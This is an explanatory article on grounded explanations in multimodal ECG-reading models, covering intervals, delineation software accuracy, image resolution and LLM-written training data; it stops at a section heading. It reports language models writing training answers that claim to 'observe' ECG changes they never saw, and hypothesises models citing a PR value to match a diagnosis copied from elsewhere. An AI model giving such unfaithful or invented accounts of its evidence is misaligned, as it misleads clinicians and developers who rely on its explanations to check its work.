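# Grounded explanation in multimodal medical models: tying an ECG diagnosis to measured waveform evidence

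## What an ECG shows and what a grounded explanation must contain

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Clinicians use it to detect abnormal rhythms, faults in electrical conduction, thickened heart muscle and heart attacks. Most ECG machines attach a preliminary automatic reading, which a clinician then confirms or corrects. In the last few years, researchers have also built multimodal models to name a diagnosis from an ECG and explain it in sentences. These are language models that take in signals or images as well as text.

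A grounded explanation ties the diagnosis to features that a second person could measure on the same recording. "First-degree AV block, because the PR interval is 220 ms" is grounded, but "because conduction looks slow" is not, since it names no measurable feature. To judge the 220 ms claim, a reader must know what a PR interval is, how long it should be, and where to find it on the recording.

### The heartbeat as a recording

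The electrical signal for a normal heartbeat starts in the sinoatrial node, a patch of cells in the right atrium. It spreads across both atria (the upper chambers), slows at the atrioventricular (AV) node, and then runs through the ventricles, the lower chambers that do most of the pumping. According to StatPearls, an online reference for clinicians, the P wave on the ECG shows the atria depolarising, the electrical change that triggers contraction. The QRS complex shows the ventricles depolarising, and the T wave shows them recovering before the next beat.

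A standard recording shows each beat from 12 viewpoints, called leads. Six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) record the heart's electrical activity in a vertical plane, and six chest leads (V1 to V6) record it in a horizontal one. A lead shows an upward deflection when depolarisation moves towards its positive end and a downward one when depolarisation moves away. The same beat can therefore point up in lead I and down in lead II, and a clinician can work out which way the current travelled from the pattern across leads.

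Many of the numbers in a grounded explanation are intervals, durations between marked points of the heartbeat.

| Interval | What it spans | Usual adult limits |
|---|---|---|
| PR | start of the P wave to start of the QRS complex | 120–200 ms |
| QRS | start to end of the QRS complex | up to 110 or 120 ms, depending on the source |
| QT | start of the QRS complex to end of the T wave | corrected for heart rate: under 450 ms in men, under 460 ms in women |
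| RR | one R peak to the next | 600–1,000 ms, which is 100 to 60 beats per minute |

Dividing 60,000 by the RR interval in milliseconds gives the heart rate in beats per minute. The QT interval shortens as the heart speeds up, so clinicians correct it for heart rate, most often with Bazett's formula, QTc = QT/√RR, with both intervals in seconds. A QT of 400 ms is unremarkable at 60 beats per minute, but at 94 beats per minute (an RR of 640 ms) it corrects to 500 ms, well above the limits that *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, a review article, attributes to the American cardiology societies.

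Sources disagree on some of these limits. *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram* (Surawicz, Childers and colleagues, 2009) recommends treating any QRS duration over 110 ms as abnormal in people older than 16. StatPearls and the review article set the limit at 120 ms, so a QRS of 115 ms is normal by their standard but abnormal by the 2009 one.

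An interval's duration also depends on the measurement convention. Surawicz and colleagues preferred "global" intervals, which run from the earliest onset in any lead to the latest end in any lead, so they are longer than intervals from a single lead. One person measuring lead II and another measuring all 12 leads can report different QRS durations for the same beat and both be right. An explanation that gives a duration without its lead or method therefore leaves some room for dispute.

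An ECG reaches a model in one of two forms. The first is the voltage series, which lists each lead's voltages at fixed time steps. At 500 samples a second, a common rate, ten seconds of a 12-lead ECG make a table of 12 rows and 5,000 columns, with 2 ms between neighbouring columns.

The other is the printed trace, or a scan or photograph of it. According to Empendium's textbook chapter *Standard Electrocardiography*, one small box of the grid (1 mm) is 40 ms at the standard paper speed of 25 mm/s. Height usually shows voltage at 10 mm per millivolt. At this speed, the 200 ms limit for the PR interval is 5 mm and a PR interval of 220 ms is 5.5 mm, so diagnosing first-degree AV block in that case depends on a difference of half a millimetre. The clinical study *Cardiac conduction system abnormalities in ankylosing spondylitis* recorded its ECGs at 50 mm/s, where 1 mm is 20 ms, so anyone who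 applied the 25 mm/s scale to those traces would double every interval.

The signal is better to measure than an image, but it is not always available. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images*, built their model PULSE to read images because clinics with few resources may have only a printout or an image file. They plotted their training images from stored signals and added creases, wrinkles and rotation to imitate paper. Lan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, gave their model both forms, arguing that a signal model may miss spatial patterns across the leads and an image model may miss fine timing. They also plotted their images from the signals, so the images contain no information about the heart that the signals lack. Any gain from adding the images must come from how the model processes them.

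### From recording to sentence

A language model works on sequences of vectors, lists of numbers that normally represent tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers add two neural networks to put an ECG into that sequence. An encoder turns the signal or image into feature vectors, one for each patch of the recording. A smaller network, the projector, converts those vectors to the size and format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the result with the user's question and writes its answer one token at a time.

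PULSE has a single encoder, for images. GEM has two: ECG-CoCa for the signal, a network that other researchers had trained on pairs of ECGs and texts, and CLIP for the picture, a general-purpose image encoder. A first projector brings the signal vectors to the same length as the image vectors, and a second, shared projector maps both into the language model's space. The input to the language model is then

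$$\mathbf{x} = [\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{signal}},\ \mathbf{h}_{\text{image}},\ \mathbf{h}_{\text{question}}\,],$$

three blocks of vectors laid end to end. In both projects the developers froze the encoders and trained the projectors and the language model on pairs of question and target answer. The training objective is to minimise

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(y_j \mid \mathbf{x}, y_{<j}),$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the tokens of the target answer and $y_{<j}$ are those before the $j$-th. Put in words, the model should give high probability to the next token of the target text, given the recording, the question and the answer so far.

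No step in this arrangement measures the PR interval by locating the start of the P wave and the start of the QRS complex and subtracting one time from the other. The encoder's vectors may carry information about the interval, and the language model may learn to use it. But the model can lower the loss just as well by learning that, in the target texts, "first-degree AV block" tends to go with "prolonged PR interval" and that numbers a little over 200 tend to come next. The loss also doesn't depend on how close a wrong number is to the right one. If the target is 220, a model that favours 222 and one that favours 420 receive the same penalty if they assign the same probability to the correct tokens. Lan and colleagues measured intervals with conventional software, but they used the measurements to write the training answers. When GEM answers a question, its input is the signal, the picture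 and the question, with no table of intervals.

Fluency is therefore weak evidence that the model measured anything. Liu and colleagues published an ECG reading by GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. The reading covers rate and rhythm, PR interval, QRS complex, ST segment (the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave) and other abnormalities in textbook order, and concludes that the patient has atrial fibrillation. Its vocabulary is correct, and absent P waves with an irregular rhythm are the signs of atrial fibrillation, but the diagnosis was wrong for that recording. The reading also gives no durations in milliseconds, so a reader can check little of it without rereading the ECG from the beginning.

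### Accurate, sufficient, faithful

A number gives the reader something to check, but judging an explanation such as *first-degree AV block, because the PR interval is 220 ms* means answering three separate questions.

The evidence is **accurate** if the PR interval on this recording is 220 ms, within the method's margin of error. Checking this requires the recording itself.

The explanation is **sufficient** if a PR interval of 220 ms, assuming that value is correct, meets accepted criteria for the diagnosis. A reader can check this against a textbook without the recording. StatPearls defines first-degree AV block as a PR interval longer than 200 ms, with a single P wave before every QRS complex.

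The explanation is **faithful** if the model's diagnosis depended on the PR interval. This is a fact about the model, so checking the recording or the textbook can't establish it. One way to test it is to change the PR interval in the recording to 160 ms, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model still makes the diagnosis.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. For example, if the true PR interval is 180 ms and the model in effect places the start of the P wave 40 ms too early (one small box on paper), it arrives at 220 ms and diagnoses a block. The model did rely on this measurement, which would justify the diagnosis if it were true, but the measurement is inaccurate and the patient's conduction is normal.

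Now suppose the PR interval is 190 ms, and the model reports it correctly and diagnoses first-degree AV block because of it. The evidence is accurate and the explanation is faithful, but 190 ms does not meet the criterion. A PR interval of 220 ms can also support the wrong diagnosis, even if the value is accurate and the model used it. In second-degree AV block, some P waves have no QRS complex after them, but the conducted beats can still have a long PR interval. An explanation that cites only the 220 ms would then support first-degree block, because it omits the requirement that a QRS complex follow every P wave.

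Finally, suppose that the PR interval is 220 ms, every P wave is followed by a QRS complex, and the diagnosis is correct. However, the training images often included the ECG machine's own printed reading, and the model learned to copy the diagnosis from it and add the sentence that usually accompanies that diagnosis. The explanation is unfaithful even though its evidence is accurate and sufficient, and a reader could not tell this from the text alone. If someone shortened the PR interval to 160 ms, the model would still give the same diagnosis, perhaps still citing "220 ms".

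If the evidence is accurate and sufficient, the diagnosis is correct by the chosen criteria, however the model reached it. Faithfulness adds no further support for this patient's diagnosis, but it matters for the next patient, because a model that relied on a reading printed in the corner of the image may fail when that reading is missing.

Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on the chosen criteria. The ankylosing spondylitis study diagnosed first-degree AV block at PR intervals of 220 ms or more, in line with its own clinical routine, and then applied a limit of 200 ms to compare its results with a Dutch study. A PR interval of 210 ms meets StatPearls' definition but not the study's main one, even when nobody disputes the waveform. Anyone who scores explanations for sufficiency therefore has to fix the criterion beforehand.

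### A right answer with its evidence reversed

Real training data can pair a correct diagnosis with incorrect evidence. Lan and colleagues reprint an example from PULSE's training data, in which a language model had written the explanations largely from existing clinical reports. The example is a multiple-choice question about the QRS axis. The target answer is left axis deviation, which Lan and colleagues do not dispute, but the accompanying explanation describes this as a mainly negative QRS complex in lead I and a positive one in lead II. Their note below the example gives the opposite rule, that the complex is positive in lead I and negative in leads II, III and aVF.

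Textbook definitions support the note. The axis is the overall direction in which depolarisation travels through the ventricles, expressed as an angle in the vertical plane. Zero degrees points to the patient's left and +90° points straight down. StatPearls' *Electrical Right and Left Axis Deviation* places lead I at 0°, lead II at +60° and aVF at +90°, and puts the normal adult axis between −30° and +90°. Left axis deviation runs from −30° to −90° and right axis deviation from +90° to 180°, and Merck Manuals give the same ranges. A lead shows a positive QRS complex when the axis is within 90° of the lead's direction, and a negative one when it is further away. An axis of −60°, which is in the left-deviation range, is 60° from lead I and 120° from lead II, so lead I is positive and lead II is negative.

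The same geometry shows that the findings in the PULSE text indicate right axis deviation, the opposite of the diagnosis it gives. A negative lead I puts the axis more than 90° from 0°, on the patient's right side. A positive lead II puts it between −30° and +150°. Only directions between +90° and +150° satisfy both conditions, and all of them are right axis deviation. LITFL's *ECG Axis Interpretation*, a teaching page by emergency physicians, includes a worked example at the edge of that range, where lead I is negative, aVF is positive, lead II is evenly balanced and the axis is +150°.

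If the answer key is right, the evidence is inaccurate, because a heart with left axis deviation does not produce those deflections. It is also insufficient, because those deflections would not indicate left axis deviation even if they were present. Grading only the chosen option would still give the answer full marks, and training on the item rewards a model for both the right option and the reversed reason. Lan and colleagues chose this example to show the advantage of their own dataset over PULSE's. They call such errors occasional but do not report a rate.

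The replacement text has the leads the right way round, but its evidence is still incomplete. It supports left axis deviation with negative QRS complexes in leads II, III and aVF but does not give the QRS direction in lead I. Those three leads would also be negative at an axis of −120°, which is extreme axis deviation, a different finding. Adding "and positive in lead I" would have made the evidence sufficient.

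The same text reports premature ventricular contractions, early beats that start in the ventricles. As evidence it gives a short RR interval of 255 ms and a "compensatory pause" of 517 ms, the longer gap that tends to follow such a beat. Slides on *GEM* by Lan (2025) include part of the software's output for this recording. It lists the first three RR intervals in lead I as 390, 255 and 517 ms, which match the text's numbers, and the heart rate as 107 beats per minute. At that rate the average RR interval is about 561 ms. The 517 ms gap is longer than the two before it but shorter than this patient's average, so the measurement is accurate but doesn't show the pause the text claims. The patient may still have premature beats, since the slide shows only three intervals and a cardiologist would also look at the shape of the complexes.

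Even the limit for left axis deviation depends on the method. StatPearls' general ECG article teaches a two-lead shortcut in which a positive lead I and a negative aVF mean left axis deviation, anywhere from 0° to −90°. Its article on the axis notes that an axis of −20° is deviated by this shortcut but normal by the −30° limit, which Surawicz and colleagues also set. Lead II shows which side of that limit the axis falls on, because it is perpendicular to −30° and changes sign there. An explanation that mentions only leads I and aVF may therefore be accurate without showing that the ECG meets the stricter criterion.

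### Who needs the evidence, and for what

Clinicians are the obvious audience for a grounded explanation. Lan and colleagues write that in ordinary practice, software proposes a reading and a clinician validates it against the 12-lead trace, taking the patient's circumstances into account. If the software gives only a diagnosis, the clinician must either repeat the whole reading or trust the answer. If it also reports "PR interval 220 ms", the clinician can measure that one interval, which spans about five and a half small boxes, and then look quickly for dropped beats.

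Specific evidence also helps when an ECG has been recorded incorrectly. StatPearls lists swapped arm electrodes among the causes of apparent right axis deviation. A clinician who reads "right axis deviation, because the QRS complex is negative in lead I" knows which lead to check, and may consider swapped electrodes before a right ventricular problem.

For this job, an explanation mainly needs to be accurate and sufficient. The clinician wants to know whether the diagnosis is right, and a true measurement that meets the criterion justifies it even if the model reached it another way. But such an explanation doesn't show that the model used that measurement. Lan and colleagues ask that a trustworthy model highlight the features that led to its conclusion, which requires faithfulness as well. A clinician who has checked ten accurate explanations may reasonably start to believe that the model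 relies on the PR interval, and may check the eleventh less carefully.

Developers need faithfulness much more directly, because they have to find out why a model errs. Suppose a model keeps diagnosing first-degree AV block in patients whose PR interval is 180 ms, and each time reports the interval as 220 ms. If the explanations are faithful, the model is misreading the interval, and the developer needs to improve the encoder or use training data with better timing. If they are unfaithful, the model bases the diagnosis on something else and generates a number to match. Better timing data might then correct the number without correcting the diagnosis. Both faults produce the same explanation, so the developer has to experiment on the model to tell them apart.

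## Measuring intervals from the signal

Conventional software, the kind used to measure the intervals for GEM's training answers, filters the recording and marks where each wave starts and ends, a step called delineation. It subtracts these times to get the intervals in each beat, then combines the results across beats and leads into one value per interval that can be reported.

### Finding the edges of a wave

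A raw trace drifts slowly up and down and picks up noise from muscles and electrical equipment. Lan and colleagues used the open-source program FeatureDB for GEM, and Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how it processes the trace in *Detecting Long QT Syndrome and First-Degree Atrioventricular Block using Single-Lead AI-ECG*. FeatureDB removes the drift with a median filter, and uses a band-pass filter to remove frequencies outside the range of the heart's activity. It then finds the peaks of the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, and uses wavelet transforms to locate the start and end of each.

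A wavelet transform separates slow changes in a signal from fast ones. Kalyakulina, Yusipov and colleagues (2018), in *LUDB*, write one round of it as

$$A[k]=\sum_n x[n]\,h[2k-n],\qquad D[k]=\sum_n x[n]\,g[2k-n],$$

where $x[n]$ is the lead's voltage at sample $n$, $h$ is a filter that passes slow changes and $g$ is one that passes fast changes. Repeating the round on $A$ gives a coarser version each time. The steep, narrow QRS complex stands out at the fine levels and the broader P and T waves at coarser ones, so a program can search for each wave at the level that suits it.

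The program that Kalyakulina and colleagues tested searches first for the QRS complex, because it is usually the tallest, and then for the T wave. It searches for the P wave last, and only between a T wave and the next QRS complex, because a P wave can be as small as the noise around it. The PR interval starts at the onset of the P wave, so a diagnosis of first-degree AV block depends on one of the harder boundaries to locate. Timing errors were largest at the end of the T wave, where the QT interval ends.

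The pipeline in *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network instead, a U-Net3+. It reads one lead at a time and estimates the probability that each moment belongs to a P wave, a QRS complex, a T wave or the baseline between them. These probabilities tend to rise and fall gradually at a wave's edge, so developers still have to choose the threshold that marks the edge. In *Delineation of 12-Lead ECG Representative Beats Using Convolutional Encoder–Decoders*, Krasteva, Stoyanov and colleagues (2024) trained similar networks and set a separate threshold for each of five edges, adjusting it until the average timing error on the training data was zero.

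The KAIST pipeline then corrects the network's output with rules. It first looks for missed P waves, mainly those with no QRS complex after them. In any RR interval without a P wave, it searches for a peak that resembles the average P wave in the same lead. A candidate must last at least 60 ms, exceed 5% of the height of the neighbouring QRS complex and have the same shape of deflection. Without this step, the pipeline could misclassify second-degree AV block as first-degree.

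The pipeline then applies physiological constraints, such as one T wave per heartbeat. Finally, it keeps a wave only if the wave appears at a consistent time in at least 4 of the 12 leads. The program that Kalyakulina and colleagues tested is stricter, because it discards a wave that appears in a third of the leads or fewer. It would discard a faint P wave visible in exactly four leads, which the KAIST pipeline would keep.

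### From marked edges to one number

Once the edges of each wave are marked, an interval is the time of the later edge minus the time of the earlier one. If the P wave starts at 1,340 ms and the QRS complex at 1,560 ms, the PR interval is 220 ms. At 500 samples a second, every duration from a single beat is a multiple of 2 ms.

FeatureDB does this in every beat of every lead. Lan and colleagues kept 14 sequences per lead:

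- heart rate, and the RR intervals to the previous and the next beat
- the amplitude and duration of the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave
- the PR, QT and QTc intervals
- the duration and shape of the ST segment

For twelve leads, FeatureDB produces 168 sequences, which contain 1,680 values in a recording with ten beats. It has no trainable parameters, so it should return the same numbers for the same recording every time. Its feature list omits the QRS axis, which clinicians need to diagnose axis deviation, and the height of the ST segment, which they need to diagnose many heart attacks. The KAIST pipeline measures both.

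The units of published values also need checking. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *MEETI*, ran FeatureDB on 784,680 hospital recordings and report a median heart rate of 74.5 beats per minute and a median RR interval of 400. A rate of 74.5 corresponds to an RR interval of about 805 ms, twice the listed value. The recordings have 500 samples a second, so the RR values are almost certainly counts of samples 2 ms apart. The paper's printed example gives the other intervals in ms but lists no unit for RR.

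The same mix-up may explain the premature-beat text in GEM's training data, which gives a short RR interval of 255 ms and a pause of 517 ms. If those are sample counts, the true values are twice as large, 510 and 1,034 ms, and the pause is real. The listed heart rate of 107 beats per minute doesn't show which unit is correct, because it matches neither. The three RR values on Lan's slide average 387, which gives 155 beats per minute if they are milliseconds and 77 if they are samples.

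FeatureDB can also return a number when there is nothing to measure. In the MEETI example, the hospital's report gives atrial fibrillation, which has no P waves, yet FeatureDB lists a P wave of 94 ms and a PR interval of 102 ms. Some PR intervals ought to be missing in a hospital population that includes atrial fibrillation, but Zhang and colleagues report essentially no missing values across the dataset and present this as a sign of completeness.

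The measurements from different beats and leads still have to be reduced to a single value. According to *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset*, two widely used commercial programs, 12SL and Uni-G, first combine the recording into a median beat and take most measurements from that. The KAIST pipeline measures global intervals, the kind that Surawicz and colleagues preferred, across the leads that show the wave. It reports a prolonged PR interval if the interval exceeds 200 ms in most detected beats. The choice of method can change the finding. If six beats have a PR interval of 196 ms and four have 230 ms, the mean is about 210 ms and looks prolonged, but the median is 196 ms and the majority rule would not report a prolonged interval.

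### Scores on the LUDB database

Kalyakulina and colleagues published LUDB, a database of 200 ten-second recordings from 200 people. Two cardiologists marked 58,429 waves, working on each lead separately, and agreed on every mark. Oh and colleagues split the recordings at random three times, each time using 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They compared their pipeline with U-Net3+ alone and with two conventional programs, ecgpuwave and NeuroKit2. The table gives recall (the share of the cardiologists' marks that the program found), then precision (the share of the program's marks that matched the cardiologists'), for the four edges that define the PR, QRS and QT intervals.

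| Method | P onset | QRS onset | QRS end | T end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecgpuwave | 0.872 / 0.818 | 0.993 / 0.998 | 0.992 / 0.997 | 0.848 / 0.911 |
| NeuroKit2 | 0.969 / 0.762 | 0.861 / 0.854 | 0.796 / 0.789 | 0.722 / 0.836 |
| U-Net3+ alone | 0.972 / 0.942 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.981 / 0.991 |
| Full KAIST pipeline | 0.978 / 0.934 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.995 / 0.991 |

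The comparison somewhat favours the neural networks, since they were trained on LUDB recordings marked by the same two cardiologists. Each test set has only about 20 recordings. The corrections lower the precision for P onset by 0.008, much less than the 95% confidence interval of ±0.036. Oh and colleagues attribute this drop to LUDB, whose cardiologists left P waves without a QRS complex unmarked, so the pipeline is penalised for finding them.

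The bigger limitation is the definition of a correct mark. Oh and colleagues followed a convention of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, an American standards body, and accepted any mark within 150 ms of the cardiologists', which is longer than a normal QRS complex lasts. A program could mark the start of a 100 ms QRS complex 100 ms too early and the end 100 ms too late, and both marks would count as correct even though the reported duration would be 300 ms. Placing the P onset 60 ms too early would turn a normal PR interval of 160 ms into one of 220 ms without lowering the score. The perfect QRS scores therefore show that the pipeline finds the complexes, but not that it measures their duration accurately.

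Kalyakulina and colleagues used the same window but also computed how far each accepted mark was from the cardiologists'. They compared the spread of those errors with a tolerance of twice the spread among experts in an earlier European project. On LUDB, only the spread for QRS onset exceeded the tolerance, by 1.2 ms.

### Errors in milliseconds

An international standard for electrocardiographs, IEC 60601-2-25:2011, sets a test for interval measurements. As Krasteva and colleagues describe it, a manufacturer measures the intervals in 100 specified recordings from the Common Standards for Electrocardiography (CSE) database and subtracts the reference values. The manufacturer may discard the eight errors furthest from the mean, and the mean and standard deviation of the rest must stay within fixed limits. Krasteva and colleagues tested four networks this way, and only the simplest, CED-Net,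 met every limit.

| Measurement | Limit on mean error | Limit on standard deviation | CED-Net, mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| P wave | ±10 ms | 15 ms | 2.6 ± 11.0 ms |
| PR interval | ±10 ms | 10 ms | 0.9 ± 5.8 ms |
| QRS complex | ±10 ms | 10 ms | −2.4 ± 5.4 ms |
| QT interval | ±25 ms | 30 ms | −0.7 ± 10.3 ms |

These are good results under favourable conditions. CED-Net measured one averaged beat per recording, in which much of the noise had cancelled out, and its score excludes the eight worst cases. The other three networks exceeded the limit for the PR interval by up to 4 ms. One of them, a U-Net related to the KAIST network, had average errors of up to 20 ms, with standard deviations of up to 65 ms, when Krasteva and colleagues added artificial noise. The KAIST network may have the same weakness, which the LUDB scores could not rule out.

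Software also helped produce the reference values. According to *A wavelet-based VCG QRS loop boundaries and isoelectric coordinates detector*, the CSE database supplies the median marks of five cardiologists and of nine computer programs. The cardiologists read only every fifth recording and the waves on which the programs disagreed markedly. *Optimizing Wavelet ECG Watermarking to Maintain Measurement Performance According to Industrial Standard* instead reports 20 programs and two human experts. In both accounts, a low error against these values means agreement with a consensus of experts and older programs.

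Errors are larger for single beats or single leads. On the QT Database, a collection of two-lead recordings, *A wavelet-based ECG delineation algorithm for 32-bit integer online processing* reports error standard deviations of 13.4 ms for the P onset and 7.2 ms for the QRS onset. If the two errors are independent, the error in the PR interval has a standard deviation of about 15 ms. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch* compares a watch algorithm's measurements with cardiologists' and finds a mean difference of −2.8 ms for the PR interval, but a standard deviation of 17 ms. Nearly 98% of the PR differences were under 40 ms, though an error of nearly 40 ms can make a normal PR interval appear prolonged.

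FeatureDB did worse on some measurements. Fan and colleagues ran it on one lead of 21,354 recordings and compared it with the two commercial 12-lead programs.

| Median | FeatureDB | 12SL | Uni-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR interval | 139 ms | 162 ms | 160 ms |
| QRS duration | 132 ms | 94 ms | 96 ms |
| QT interval | 393 ms | 394 ms | 396 ms |

Measuring from one lead cannot explain the long QRS durations, because a single-lead duration should be shorter than a global one. Placing the QRS onset too early would lengthen the measured QRS duration and shorten the PR interval, but the QT interval would stay the same only if the end of the T wave were also placed too early.

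With the textbook limit of 200 ms, FeatureDB's PR intervals identified only 29% of the patients with first-degree AV block. Fan and colleagues lowered the limit to 160 ms, which raised this to 76% but reduced the share of other patients correctly cleared from 98% to 81%. They see the shift as a difference between algorithms that calibration can fix. That is reasonable for a detector but not for an explanation, because a PR interval of 170 ms is below the textbook limit and so isn't evidence of first-degree AV block.

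The measurements in GEM's training data came from running FeatureDB on all 12 leads of other recordings, so these error rates may not carry over exactly. Still, the median PR interval in MEETI is 140 ms, almost the same as in Fan and colleagues' data. The median QRS duration in MEETI is a plausible 91 ms, but the middle half of the values span 70 ms, compared with 16 ms for 12SL in Fan and colleagues' comparison. The patient groups differ, but a gap this large suggests considerable measurement error.

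Fan and colleagues also report that more than 94% of FeatureDB's results fell within the "limits of agreement" with each commercial program. Those limits are the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, so they contain about 95% of any roughly bell-shaped set of differences, however large the differences are. By this measure, ECGDeli, an open-source program with a median PR interval of 272 ms on the same recordings, agreed with FeatureDB about as often as the commercial programs did.

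Experts also disagree. Two cardiologists marked 369 single-lead recordings for Fan and colleagues, and their measurements correlated at 0.940 for QT interval and 0.872 for PR interval, but at only 0.501 for QRS duration, for which their medians were 106 and 118 ms. FeatureDB's QRS durations correlated at 0.807 with one cardiologist's and 0.305 with the other's, so its apparent accuracy depends heavily on who supplies the reference. Krasteva and colleagues cite a study in which the spread between investigators' measurements of ECG intervals was 39 to 99 ms. LUDB cannot show how much experts disagree, because its two cardiologists recorded only the marks they had agreed on.

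### When a value sits near a limit

Suppose the true QRS duration is 121 ms and the criterion is "over 120 ms". The duration exceeds the threshold by 1 ms, half the time between two samples. With CED-Net's average error of −2.4 ms and standard deviation of 5.4 ms, and assuming normally distributed errors, the measured value would be 120 ms or less about 60% of the time. The true duration would have to reach about 131 ms before the network reported more than 120 ms in 95% of cases. Citing "QRS 121 ms" as proof of a conduction delay therefore assumes a precision that no program in these tests achieved. Oh and colleagues avoided the problem in their benchmark by excluding borderline recordings, such as those with a PR interval of 205 ms.

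The corrected QT interval (QTc) depends on the choice of formula as well as on measurement error. Fridericia's formula, $\text{QTc}=\text{QT}/\sqrt[3]{\text{RR}}$, uses the cube root of the RR interval, while Bazett's uses the square root. At 100 beats a minute, the RR interval is 0.6 s, and a QT interval of 400 ms becomes 516 ms by Bazett and 474 ms by Fridericia. Both values exceed the usual limits, but only Bazett's exceeds 500 ms, which many clinicians treat as a sign of high risk. At the same heart rate, a QT interval of 360 ms is prolonged by Bazett (465 ms) but normal by Fridericia (427 ms). At slow rates, Fridericia gives the higher value. At 50 beats a minute, a QT interval of 480 ms corrects to 438 ms by Bazett and 452 ms by Fridericia, so only Fridericia's value exceeds the 450 ms limit for men.

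In Fan and colleagues' comparison, Uni-G's median QT interval is 2 ms longer than 12SL's, yet its median QTc is 12 ms shorter, at 418 against 430 ms. The recordings and their heart rates are the same, so the most likely cause is a different heart-rate correction. The MEETI example lists a QT interval of 404 ms, a heart rate of 82 beats per minute and a QTc of 477 ms, which is close to the 472 ms given by Bazett's formula and far from the 448 ms given by Fridericia's. Readers can check a QTc in an explanation only if the text also gives the formula, the QT interval and the heart rate.

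### What an image loses

Using an image of the ECG further limits timing precision. Zhang and colleagues plotted their images at 25 mm/s and 300 dots per inch, which is about 295 pixels per second, or 3.4 ms per pixel, so ten seconds span about 2,950 pixels. CLIP, GEM's image encoder, takes square inputs of 224 or 336 pixels a side, depending on the version. Some multimodal models split a large image into 336-pixel tiles to keep more detail. The table assumes that ten seconds of ECG fill the full width of the image. With margins, each pixel would cover more time.

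| Input | Time per step | Steps between a PR interval of 200 ms and one of 220 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, 500 samples a second | 2 ms | 10 |
| Plot at 300 dots per inch | 3.4 ms | 5.9 |
| Signal, 100 samples a second | 10 ms | 2 |
| Two 336-pixel tiles side by side | 14.9 ms | 1.3 |
| One 336-pixel image | 29.8 ms | 0.7 |
| One 224-pixel image | 44.6 ms | 0.4 |

In a single image 336 pixels wide, a normal QRS complex of 90 ms spans three pixels, and the difference between a normal and a prolonged PR interval is less than one pixel. Some of that difference may survive as shades of grey, because shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, but a model would have to learn to read a duration from faint differences in shading. Models that take in the raw signal can lose detail too. Oh and colleagues gave OpenTSLM, a time-series language model, 100 samples a second, or one every 10 ms.

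A clinic that has only paper ECGs can also recover the signal first and then run ordinary delineation software. To recover the signal, a program straightens the photograph, finds the grid, separates the trace from the grid lines and converts each position into milliseconds and millivolts. Any error in the time scale affects every interval, so a 5% overestimate turns a PR interval of 195 ms into 205 ms.

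The usual printed layout also leaves out data. It arranges the leads in four columns of three and shows each lead for 2.5 seconds, or about three beats at 75 beats a minute. Only three leads are shown at any given moment, and the longer strip at the bottom usually repeats one of the 12. Even if the program recovered the trace perfectly, there would be too few leads to apply the KAIST rule that four must agree on a wave.

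In the 2024 George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge, teams recovered signals from ECG images and were scored by signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the recovered voltages with the originals. This is a sensible measure of the overall trace, but the P wave contributes little to it because it is small. A recovered signal could therefore score well even if its P onset were 20 ms out of place. To detect such errors, a developer would have to run the same delineation program on the original and recovered signals and compare the intervals in milliseconds.

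## Writing training explanations from measurements

A multimodal model learns to explain by imitating target answers, so training it to cite a PR interval requires thousands of answers that cite one. Hospital archives rarely contain such answers. MIMIC-IV-ECG, a public archive of about 800,000 ten-second recordings from a Boston hospital, includes reports as short as "Atrial fibrillation." Even a longer report, "Sinus rhythm; Right bundle branch block; Abnormal ECG", gives no duration, voltage or lead.

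Cardiologists could write fuller explanations, but at five minutes each, 30,000 would take 2,500 hours. Developers have therefore used general-purpose language models instead. In this section, the "writing model" writes the training text, and the "student" is the multimodal model trained on it. Developers' methods differ mainly in which facts about the recording they give the writing model.

### ECGInstruct: reports without the recording

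Liu and colleagues built ECGInstruct, a set of about 1.2 million examples, to train PULSE. For two archives, MIMIC-IV-ECG and the German PTB-XL, they gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, each clinical report and a question type, such as multiple choice, but no signal, picture or measurement. They instructed it to write a demanding question about the ECG and answer it as if looking at the trace, using only facts from the report and never mentioning the report. A third archive, from Brazil, has diagnostic labels but no full reports, so they used fixed templates to turn the labels into questions and answers.

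Another prompt asked the model to expand a report into at least four sentences without adding anything new. When the report is just "atrial fibrillation," the model can't do both. It can reach four sentences only by adding general knowledge about the condition, which is not evidence about the recording, or by inventing details.

One published training example asks where an old heart attack occurred. The model that wrote the answer used the words "We can observe" and cited changes in leads II, III and aVF, but it had not observed any changes. It could have inferred the leads from the word "inferior" in the report, because textbooks associate those three leads with the heart's inferior wall.

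Another example, from PTB-XL, lists "peripheral hypotension" among the ECG findings and explains it as low blood pressure in the peripheral arteries, which an ECG does not measure. The term most likely comes from the German *periphere Niederspannung*, which means low voltage in the limb leads. The same text mentions an "exaggerated left type" and explains it as increased electrical activity in the left ventricle. German cardiologists use *überdrehter Linkstyp* for marked left axis deviation, which concerns the direction of the current. The student model, PULSE, seems to have learned this mistake. In a published test case whose reference report gives left axis deviation, it describes an "overdriven left type" and explains it as dominance of the left ventricle.

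Liu and colleagues filtered their data with a second language model, which scored answers from 0 to 5 and flagged low-scoring ones for human experts. The model received only the report, the question and the answer, so it could detect when an answer contradicted the report but not when it contradicted the trace. Answers that quoted the report directly could score at most 2, which favours paraphrase over the report's own wording.

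### ECG-Grounding and MEETI: reports plus measurements

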